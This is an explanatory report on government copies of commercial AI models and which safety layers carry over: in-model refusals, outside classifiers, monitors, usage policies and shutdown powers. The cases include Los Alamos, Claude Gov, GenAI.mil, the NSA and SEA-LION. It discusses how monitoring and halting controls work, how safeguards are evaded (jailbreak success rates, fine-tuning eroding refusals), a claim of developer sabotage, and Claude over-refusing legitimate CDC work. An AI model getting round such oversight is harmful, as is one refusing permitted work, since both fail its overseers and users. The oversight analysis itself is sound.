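# Government copies of private AI models and the transfer of safety practices

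## What a government copy is and what keeps the original safe

A government copy is an AI model that a state runs, adapts or builds itself, and that is based on or imitates a private developer's model. Most are large language models, which write text and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Private companies make the strongest models, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways states have obtained their own versions. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages whose later versions are built on models that companies had already published. France and Germany have partnered with the developer Mistral AI and the software firm SAP on a system for public administration that runs in European data centres.

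Renting access to a model is different from holding a copy. British civil servants built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, but according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a tool like this sends questions to the vendor's servers, the government is using the original model, with the vendor's controls still in place. A copy gives the state some of what the vendor had, and its safety depends a good deal on which parts are transferred.

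### How developers make a model

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each small processing unit in a network affects the next. Training software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this billions or trillions of times.

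The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the text. Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge and will continue more or less any text it receives, including a harmful request. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change a model's behaviour, turns the base model into an assistant. In one common form, people rate the model's answers and software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Engineers then combine the model with other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. After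 deployment, the developer monitors how people use the system and issues updates.

By then the developer holds much more than the weights. It has the code that trains the model and serves it to customers, the training data (including the human ratings), test suites, and logs of what users have asked and what went wrong. It also has people who remember why they made each choice. Lu and colleagues warn that the departure of one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years.

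### Four layers of safety measures

In-model safeguards are safe behaviours that training has put into the weights, such as declining to write a fraudulent email in a bank's name. The refusal comes from the same weights that produce the model's grammar, so a ministry that copies the weights onto its own servers also copies the refusal. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), a proposal for checking a model's internal activity while it writes, points out that the provider sets this layer and that an operator who wants its own restriction must train the model further. Further training can weaken the refusals already there.

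Surrounding safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, run outside the weights, as separate software on the servers of the developer or its cloud partner. Two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show how much can depend on them. Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, are the same underlying model. Anthropic placed classifiers around Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 users. It also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos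 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing for the November versions. A state that received only the weights would therefore have something closer to Mythos than to Fable, even if its contract were for Fable.

The usage policy, the developer's rules on what a customer may do with the model, is part of a contract. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives two of Anthropic's rules for government customers, over which the company and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026: no mass domestic surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. Rules like these have force largely because the developer can see what customers do and close their accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that when customers reach a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to the developer's servers, the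 developer can check who they are, monitor for misuse and enforce its policy. If the weights are behind a ministry's firewall, the policy may still bind the ministry in law, but the developer has no way to notice a breach.

Safety practices are the tests, documents, staff, routines and powers to stop that a developer uses to keep a model safe, and they are part of an organisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers how to contain models in sealed-off environments during research, how to test and closely monitor them when staff begin to use them, and how to respond to incidents. One central system can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A ministry could install the same system and still have nobody on night duty with the authority to use it.

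The companies are still developing some of this layer themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says it is working towards that standard. An official who asks a vendor for its safety case may find that no complete one exists.

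Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who had ten tries could still get past the safeguards of then-recent models about half the time. To illustrate the benefit of stacking with invented figures, suppose that in-model refusals miss one harmful request in 10 and an outside filter misses one in 20. If the two fail independently, the share that gets through is 1/10 × 1/20, or one in 200. Removing the filter raises that to one in 10, twenty times as many, even though the weights are unchanged. The true benefit is probably smaller because real failures are seldom independent, and a disguise that gets past the model may get past the filter too. Still, *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) is right to count even a hardened model as only one layer of protection that needs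 others around it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. Toh and Jain are writing about public release, where anyone can download the weights. A ministry is a single, known holder and can rebuild most of these controls for its own users, but it has to do so itself, and it is then responsible for restraining its own use of the model.

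### Five routes to a copy

States can obtain a copy in five ways:

- Hosting: the developer installs its own model, weights included, on machines that the state controls or has approved.
- Building: the state trains a model from scratch, or adapts an open-weight model, which is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.
- Distillation: the state trains a "student" model on the answers of the developer's "teacher" model, without ever holding the teacher's weights.
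- Compulsion: the state uses its legal powers to make a developer supply, alter or hand over a model.
- Takeover: the state takes control of the developer itself, or of the part of it that makes the models.

The routes differ in which layers they can transfer. With hosting, the developer is still cooperating and can in principle supply something from all four. An open-weight model comes with its in-model safeguards and usually a licence, and whoever downloads it must provide the rest. Distillation passes on only the behaviour that appears in the original model's answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A set that small can teach a skill while containing hardly any refusals. A model that a state trains from scratch, such as Switzerland's Apertus, inherits no company's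 safeguards.

There is no sharp line between compelling a company and taking it over. The Cairo Review places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that starts with reporting duties and priority access, and suggests asking who has custody of a model and who decides on its release. Only a takeover could give the government the developer's staff and routines intact, provided that the staff stay.

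### Why states want copies

The most obvious reason for a government to want its own copy of a model is secrecy. Using an API sends data outside the government's network, which rules out APIs for much classified work and makes them awkward for tax records or court files.

A second motive is independence. Lu and colleagues note that a vendor may change its prices, alter how a system performs or suspend the service without warning, and that a government may need the system most during a cyberattack or a disaster. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) raises the same worry about public help services that depend on a few global firms. Grogan (2026) goes furthest in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a government that holds the weights has the capability on its own terms because no vendor can take it away. That is correct about supply, but it is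 a disadvantage for safety, since a vendor that cannot withdraw the model also cannot withdraw a faulty version or send out a repaired filter overnight.

Language matters most to countries that the big developers serve badly. Singapore's team built on open models but found that many of them had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese or Lao, so it trained an existing model further on a large body of text, a step called continued pretraining. The cost argument for an internal system is weaker than it first appears. Lu and colleagues accept that, because vendors charge by use, heavy use over several years can cost more than maintaining an internal system. But they also cite New York City's internally developed legal chatbot, which cost over $600,000 and which the city shut down after it gave unreliable advice.

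A state may also want its own copy to be free of the vendor's rules. There is a serious argument for this, since legislatures and courts ordinarily decide what a government may do, and a supplier's terms of service are an odd place to settle questions of war or policing. But the vendor's rules may be stricter than the law, or may cover uses the law does not yet address, and nothing automatically replaces them when they no longer apply. A state that wants a copy for secrecy or language loses safety layers as a side effect, but one that wants to escape the vendor's rules is removing a layer deliberately and should be able to say what will replace it.

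### As capable is a different question from as safe

Officials who compare a copy with the original tend to ask whether it does the same work. Ordinary tasks, such as summarising a file, translating a letter or finding an error in a spreadsheet, test that capability fairly well, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the copy is as safe. In more than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, no request fell back to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed in effect exactly as Mythos 5 did. An official who tried both on a week of office work would probably have found no difference between a model with its cybersecurity safeguards on and the same model with them off.

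Published safety results need the same care. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests it tried, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting round safeguards. This is a strong result for Fable 5 as Anthropic serves it, with classifiers, but it isn't evidence about the bare weights on another computer. Toh and Jain similarly note that an evaluation covers one specific version of a model, and that a version fine-tuned later might have failed it.

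A copy can also have weaker safeguards than the original without being more dangerous. A small distilled model may refuse less often than its teacher but be unable to help with anything very dangerous. A copy on a closed network, open only to vetted staff, faces fewer attackers than a public chatbot. Calling a copy "as safe as the original" therefore means little without specifying what the copy is for and who will use it.

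### What one ministry would have to ask for

Take an invented labour ministry in a country with two official languages, of which commercial models handle only one well. Its staff use a commercial model over an API to look up benefit rules. The minister now wants a copy in the ministry's own data centre, so that caseworkers can use it on claimants' files. The first draft of the request to the vendor asks for the weights and the software to run them. That would secure the capability and the in-model safeguards. A fuller request would look something like this:

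| What to ask for | Why the ministry needs it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, serving code and a record of the safety training | To run the model and know which behaviour the vendor trained in | The vendor may refuse to let the weights out of its control |
| Filters, with their settings | They run outside the weights | The vendor tuned them for the general public, and caseworkers will trip them with legitimate questions about fraud or violence |
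| Monitoring tools and a summary of past attacks | Nobody at the vendor will be watching this copy | Raw logs hold other customers' data |
| The usage policy, with reasons for each rule | To write house rules that cover the same dangers | Some rules protect the vendor's business more than the public |
| Test suites, past results and reports from red teams (testers who attack a system to find its faults) | To repeat the checks after every change | Tests lose their value if the questions leak into training data |
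| Notice of faults and a supply of updates | A flaw in the original is probably in the copy too | The vendor may stop supporting the version within about a year |
| Time with the vendor's safety staff | Much of the reasoning is in nobody's documents | These people are scarce and expensive |

Vendors cannot supply some items. The ministry must appoint the official who can switch the model off, and protect that person when a backlog of claims makes switching it off unpopular. It must also write the safety case for its own use of the model, because the vendor has never seen a claimant's file.

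The second language causes the most trouble, because the ministry would have to train the model further to make it fluent. The vendor's test results would then be for an earlier version of the model, so the ministry would need to repeat the safety tests in both languages. The vendor may never have written any for the smaller language. Singapore's developers had the same problem when they looked for good tests in Lao and Khmer, and had to make their own.

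## Running a developer's model on government systems

Several American agencies already have roughly what the hypothetical labour ministry wanted. Nuclear weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and the armed forces run models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on machines that the government owns or has approved, some of which are never connected to the internet. These copies are the closest to the original because they use the developer's own weights. How much else an agency gets from the developer depends largely on whether the developer can still access the network.

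### From contract to installation

The contract first sets what the agency may do with the model. The Pentagon initially worked under a loosened version of Anthropic's usage policy. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

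Security approval can take much longer. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the Top Secret clearance that let the company support classified projects. Each product also needs approval for the kind of data it will handle. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by Impact Level, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes Level 5 as the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. An official can therefore learn from a Level 5 approval where the data may be stored, but very little about how the model will answer. The approval work for ChatGPT Mil, the military version of OpenAI's product, lasted from February to the end of August 2026. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security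 Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

Delivering a model means copying its weights, and the software that runs them, onto the approved machines, which a contractor often operates. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* names the defence software company Palantir as Anthropic's partner for hosting Claude inside secure military networks. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. A third party may therefore hold the weights, and a safety agreement between the developer and the agency can leave out the people who operate the machines.

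The strictest networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to the public internet, so everything the model needs, including the right chips, must already be inside. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips was keeping the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks in May 2026. An isolated copy can easily be a generation behind the model the public uses, and it then also lacks the safety work done for the newer model.

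Developers also tune models for government work, because refusals that make sense for the general public can block legitimate tasks, such as an epidemiologist's research on a pathogen. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Developers have published little about what they change, so outsiders cannot tell which of the original model's safety results still apply.

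Updates and retirement come later, and by then the developer may have no access at all.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named Microsoft as a partner in the deployment and said the model would be o1 "or another o-series model". The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's models there by 28 August 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory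 (2025) identified the model as o3.

Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, share the machine. Planned uses include studying how plutonium ages and strengthening guardrails against biological threats.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in these announcements who holds the weights. Chips can run a model only if its weights are in their memory, so a working copy of o3's weights must be on Venado. It is less clear whether laboratory staff may open the files, copy them to another machine or train the model further. Even here a contractor is involved, since Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the government.

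OpenAI has made two safeguards public. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases", and it said its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. Safety practices like these are usually the hardest part to transfer. Los Alamos already had some relevant experience from working with OpenAI to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI did not say whether its reviewers can veto a use, who reads the logs, or whether the o3 on Venado declines the same requests as the public one. An overseer with clearance should probably ask about the veto first, because without one the reviewers can only advise.

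### Claude Gov

Much more is public about Claude Gov, the models Anthropic made for national security users, because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, that the district court ruled the designation unlawful in August, and that an appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge in a parallel case a month later.

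In its dispute with Anthropic, the government argued in a filing quoted by The News that the company might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during a military operation if it felt that the Pentagon was crossing Anthropic's red lines. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that the company could not log in to the military's systems and had no remote kill switch. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government, which had reason to prove it wrong, backed away from its own claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

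The same lack of access keeps Anthropic from stepping in when something goes wrong. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for prompts. The monitor cannot block an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores are useful only if someone in the government or at the contractor reads them and has the authority to act on a bad one.

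### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday unclassified work with AI, is less cut off. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had just 80,000 AI users that month and that 1.5 million people were using the portal by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Kelley (2026) reports almost 1.7 million users by early July, out of roughly 3 million staff. These totals can make the portal seem busier than it is. In June the Pentagon reported that over 1.6 million people had used it and had written tens of millions of prompts in six months, an average of somewhere between 12 and 60 prompts each.

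On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok, both with Level 5 approval. A defence official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil is separate from the commercial model. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), it runs in an authorised government cloud and has safeguards "at the model and platform level", and the department's data is not used to train OpenAI's public models. So at least some of the safeguards around the model seem to have carried over to this copy, although OpenAI did not list them and described them as "supporting all lawful uses".

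The government environment also limits what a model can do. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who says that work he can do in 20 minutes with Claude at home takes four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil has no API and does not work inside an email inbox. These limits are frustrating, but a model without access to email has fewer ways to do damage, and the restriction holds whatever the developer does.

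### The NSA and Mythos

It is unclear whether the NSA has ever held its own copy of Mythos or only had access to one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was calling Anthropic a risk at the time. In May officials were finalising a classified contract to keep supplying the agency with the model. The contract left out the "any lawful use" clause and barred use of the model on Americans' data. Officials said the intelligence agencies were comfortable with that limit because the law already restricts their spying on Americans.

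In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may still have had earlier versions under prior arrangements. Its red teams reportedly lost access too, because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration later lifted the ban.

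If Mythos 5 had been on an isolated network like Claude Gov's, only someone inside the government or at its contractor could have withdrawn it, not Anthropic. The sudden loss of access fits better with a service that Anthropic or a cloud partner still controlled, though officials have not described the set-up.

### Moving classified work off Anthropic

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude is the best public evidence about retirement. After the designation in early March 2026, the department planned to remove Claude from its classified networks within six months. Later that month Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that it was bringing several large language models into government-owned environments. He meant that the government would own the computers, and the models it was installing came from OpenAI and xAI. Some of the press thought he meant that the Pentagon was building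 its own models. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) includes both readings, reporting that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools and trying to "install a different large-language model".

Early estimates of how long the move would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, while Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that users were far less optimistic. They were probably describing different jobs, since the files are easy to replace, but the new model needs new security approvals and people have built software and habits around the old one. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The work already moved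 included everything on Maven, a Palantir system that helps military staff choose battlefield targets.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but this is weak evidence about safety. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries about unfamiliar mistakes. Operators spend months learning where a particular model tends to go wrong, and after a swap they may keep checking for Claude's errors while its successor makes new ones. Kahn describes Claude in this setting as more like a chatbot, with no connection to weapons, which limits the danger.

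Michael concluded that the department should never have relied on one model. Having several models protects it against losing a supplier or falling behind. It also multiplies the safety work, because each model needs its own tests and fault notices, as well as operators who know how it tends to behave.

### Who can do what

The table below shows who holds four basic powers under each arrangement. The last column is based mainly on what the court and Ramasamy said about Claude Gov. The middle column is partly inference, because the companies have not published detailed operating terms for GenAI.mil.

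| Power | Developer's ordinary cloud service | Dedicated government cloud | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the model | The developer, whenever it likes | The developer prepares the update, and the government approves changes to the environment | The developer prepares the update, the government and the cloud provider approve it, and someone inside installs it |
| See the logs | The developer, and the agency for its own staff | The agency and the cloud operator; the developer only as far as the contract allows | The government and its contractor |
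| Change refusals | The developer | The developer, by supplying a tuned version; the agency can add filters | The developer, but only through a new delivery; the agency can add filters, and can retrain the model if it has usable weights and permission |
| Switch it off | The developer or the agency | The agency or the cloud operator; the developer if the contract provides for it | The government or its contractor |

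The condition about usable weights matters because a contractor can let an agency send questions to a model without giving it access to the files. The agency can then switch off its copy but cannot alter it, which may be safer for a ministry without staff who know how to retrain a model.

### When a safety fix arrives late

Suppose a developer discovers that slightly rewording a request gets its model to reveal personal data it should protect. On its own cloud service, the developer can adjust a filter the same day, search the logs for anyone who used the trick, and then take its time training a better version.

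When the same discovery affects a model on an isolated network, the developer must first tell the customer, and it cannot find out whether anyone inside has already used the trick. If the repair is a filter, the network may have nothing to attach it to, since a monitor like Claude Gov's cannot block an answer. If the repair is a new set of weights, the Pentagon must explicitly approve and then install it, according to AIChief's report on Ramasamy's declaration. If the developer has repaired only its newest model, the network may not have the chips to run that model.

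In a hypothetical case, the network handles 20,000 requests a day and one in 10,000 triggers the flaw, causing two failures a day. A filter that goes live after one day would limit the total to two failures, while a new version that takes 60 days to approve would allow 120.

The actual delay for a Pentagon model is not public. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months from the start of work to launch, but that included building the environment, so updating a model already in place should be quicker. However, Kahn calls software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

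There is good reason for the gate, however, because a developer that can push out a repair overnight can also push out a fault or a change that the military does not want. The government said it feared this from Anthropic. An agency can keep the gate and still shorten the wait. It could require the developer to report faults within a day, and the two could agree in advance on a fast track for safety fixes. The agency could also run its own filter, which its staff can adjust without changing the weights.

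### What reaches an isolated copy

Tuning a model for government use may change the safeguards built into it. Outsiders will find it hard to check for such changes because they cannot put the same questions to the government and commercial versions.

A developer's model moves to government systems without most of its surrounding safeguards. Claude Gov kept a monitor but lost the ability to intervene, and the network's operator has to supply any stronger safeguards.

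Usage policies place fewer restrictions on models running on government systems. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon platforms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these bans as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. Other companies agreed in May to "any lawful use" on classified networks, which leaves the law as the main limit on how their models are used there.

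Hegseth objected to Anthropic's bans on the grounds that no vendor should have a veto over the department. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. If he is right, such limits are based partly on test results, and an agency that removes them should at least ask for the evidence.

Safety practices transfer only where the contract brings the developer's staff along with the model, as it did at Los Alamos. Otherwise the agency has to create its own, ideally before delivery, while the developer can still help. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon has the opportunity to test models before it deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An agency that skips those tests may first learn about a fault from its own users.

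## Building a public model from open weights or from scratch

Hosting requires the developer's agreement. A state that cannot get that agreement, or does not want to depend on it, can adapt an open-weight model or train one from scratch. AI Singapore, a publicly funded national programme, adapts open-weight models to build SEA-LION. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus from scratch. Either way, the builder has full control of the weights but cannot call on a vendor's safety staff.

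### How Singapore adapts a published model

Singapore also started by training its own models from scratch. AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, the project's public guide, lists two small first-generation models that the team pretrained itself, one with 3 billion parameters, or weights, and one with 7 billion. Every later generation builds on other developers' models. Version 2 used Meta's Llama 3, version 3 used Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and version 4 used Gemma 3, Apertus and Alibaba's Qwen3.

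TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Singaporean version, SEA-LION, was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, under 0.3% of the total. IMDA, Singapore's media regulator, describes SEA-LION in *National Multimodal LLM Programme* as inheriting the strengths of its base models. It also inherits their faults, and because the makers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data, anyone adapting one has little chance of finding those faults in the data.

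*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for version 3. The team first ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each to find the best mixture of text. It settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code, and then trained on 200 billion tokens. It included English partly to limit "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. This continued pretraining took about six days for the Llama version and ten for the Gemma version, on eight server nodes rented from Amazon.

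The extra text improved the model's command of the regional languages, but it weakened the ability to follow instructions, which Meta had already trained into Llama. To restore that ability, the team fine-tuned the model on about 9.5 million questions and answers, mostly in English, and then on another 7.3 million. Models from Google and Alibaba had written 5 million of the second set. The team also merged the model with several related ones, including Meta's original assistant, by combining their weights. A round of preference training, which rewards the better of two answers, aimed to make the model more helpful.

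Refusals come from the same late stage of training as instruction-following, so they are probably just as exposed to this kind of erosion. The scores that Ng and colleagues published show that the repair worked for language, reasoning, instruction-following and chat, but they don't show what happened to Meta's refusals.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the newest generation, which builds on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. For the larger of its two models, continued pretraining took about 187 hours on 32 chips, or roughly 6,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning started with 112 chips and ran for a day, adding about 2,700 chip-hours. Many ministries could afford this much computing. The model's overall score on SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, rose from 49.30 to 63.44.

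The base model still sets limits, partly through its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Nvidia's tokenizer cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, so a Tamil case file fills the model's working memory much faster and costs more to process. The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the layers of the model that depend on it. An official choosing a base model should run a few pages of real local text through its tokenizer before comparing anything else.

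### Safety work in local languages

AI Singapore warns on the page for its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* model, updated in May 2026, that the model "has not been aligned for safety", and tells users to do their own safety fine-tuning. The team did not test how well the model resists users who try to trick it. An earlier version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, carries the same warning about alignment. The models may still refuse some requests, because they are based on models that Alibaba trained and may retain some of their behaviour. AI Singapore does not guarantee this, so a ministry that downloads one of the models has to check for itself.

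*SEA-LION-v4.8* gives some evidence on a narrower question, which is whether a model can tell safe text from unsafe text in each language. Zero means that it does no better than guessing. These are the scores for the larger model:

| Language | Nvidia's original | After Singapore's training |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 21.35 | 34.73 |
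| Tamil | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 47.42 | 47.50 |

The model's recognition of harmful requests in Tamil went from useless to the best of the seven languages. Its recognition got worse in Filipino and Indonesian, even though its overall score rose in every language. The continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text, which might explain the drop in Filipino, but it included plenty of Indonesian text, and the Indonesian score fell further. So a ministry cannot assume that training a model on more text in a language will make it safer in that language. These scores also measure only whether the model recognises a harmful request, not whether it refuses.

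AI Singapore has mainly addressed safety with a separate filter. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to check users' requests and the main model's answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Most existing filters learn from English examples or machine translations of them, and they miss offences that take local knowledge to recognise. One leading filter let through a request that assumed every Indonesian is Muslim. Advice that suits one country can also be improper in its neighbour. At the Songkran new year festival, people in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the start, while people in Thailand do so at the end.

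The team had too few native speakers to write a training set, so it used language models to write requests and answers from the viewpoint of people in each country. A model then rated each item ten times on a five-level scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), in steps of 0.25, and the average became the item's harmfulness score. Items scoring above 0.66 were labelled harmful. For example, an item with four ratings of 0.5, four of 0.75 and two of 1 would average 0.7 and be labelled harmful. If the model had rated it only once, there would have been a 40% chance of it being labelled sensitive instead.

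This produced 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 each and found that about 8% were both poorly written and poorly labelled, most of them in Burmese. On a test of culturally sensitive content, the largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 for requests and 75.2 for answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma. The gain on answers is large, but the same researchers built the test, so an independent one would be useful.

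SEA-Guard is the clearest case so far of a public body rebuilding a surrounding safeguard that it could not get from a developer. Singapore trains its models on Khmer and Lao, but neither the filter nor the safety scores above cover those languages. A Cambodian ministry that adopted SEA-LION would first have to extend the filter and the safety testing to Khmer.

### What a licence can enforce

Anyone who adapts an open-weight model is usually still bound by its licence. AI Singapore prefers the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the model, but it warns in its guide that versions based on Llama or Gemma may carry Meta's or Google's terms. Meta's terms require services with more than 700 million users to ask for a separate licence, a threshold few ministries will reach. They also ban use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which rules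 out many government uses.

That ban did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama 2. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. The six had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Researchers at a state aircraft maker had used Llama 2 for work on electronic warfare, and another paper described a use in policing. Meta called any use by the Chinese military unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop people who already had the files.

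ChatBIT may not have performed well. Its makers used only 100,000 military dialogues, did not explain how they measured its performance and did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little data could achieve much. She had a reason to play the matter down, but her point is fair. The licence failed either way, because it banned military use regardless of how well the tool worked.

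Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so the ban now depended on which country's military was using the model. In a commentary the following July, RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, still described enforcement as a challenge. The problem has since partly gone away, but only because military users can now choose a capable model whose licence contains no such ban, such as the MIT-licensed SEA-LION version built on Qwen.

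A licence still has some force over a government that answers to courts and auditors. Such a government should read the base model's terms as well as the adapter's, and note which uses they prohibit.

### South Korea's dispute over "from scratch"

A country that wants independence from foreign developers has to decide how much it can borrow from them. South Korea faced that question in January 2026, during a contest to choose national AI models. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, the government planned to narrow five teams to two by the end of the year and then give the winners more resources. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the first round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user feedback.

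NC AI came last and was eliminated. Unexpectedly, so was Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known technology companies. It had used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, which turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process, and had left their weights unchanged. The science ministry allowed open-source tools but required teams to reset the weights and retrain them on their own data. According to DigitalToday, the ministry also stressed that fine-tuning a foreign model does not count as building a domestic one. Every SEA-LION model since version 2 would fail that standard.

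Naver replied that it had its own encoder, and SemiAnalysis pointed out in its defence that the encoders are separate networks from the language model. The dependence is limited, because a team could replace an encoder later. But until it does, the state cannot fully examine how that part of its model was trained to process images or audio.

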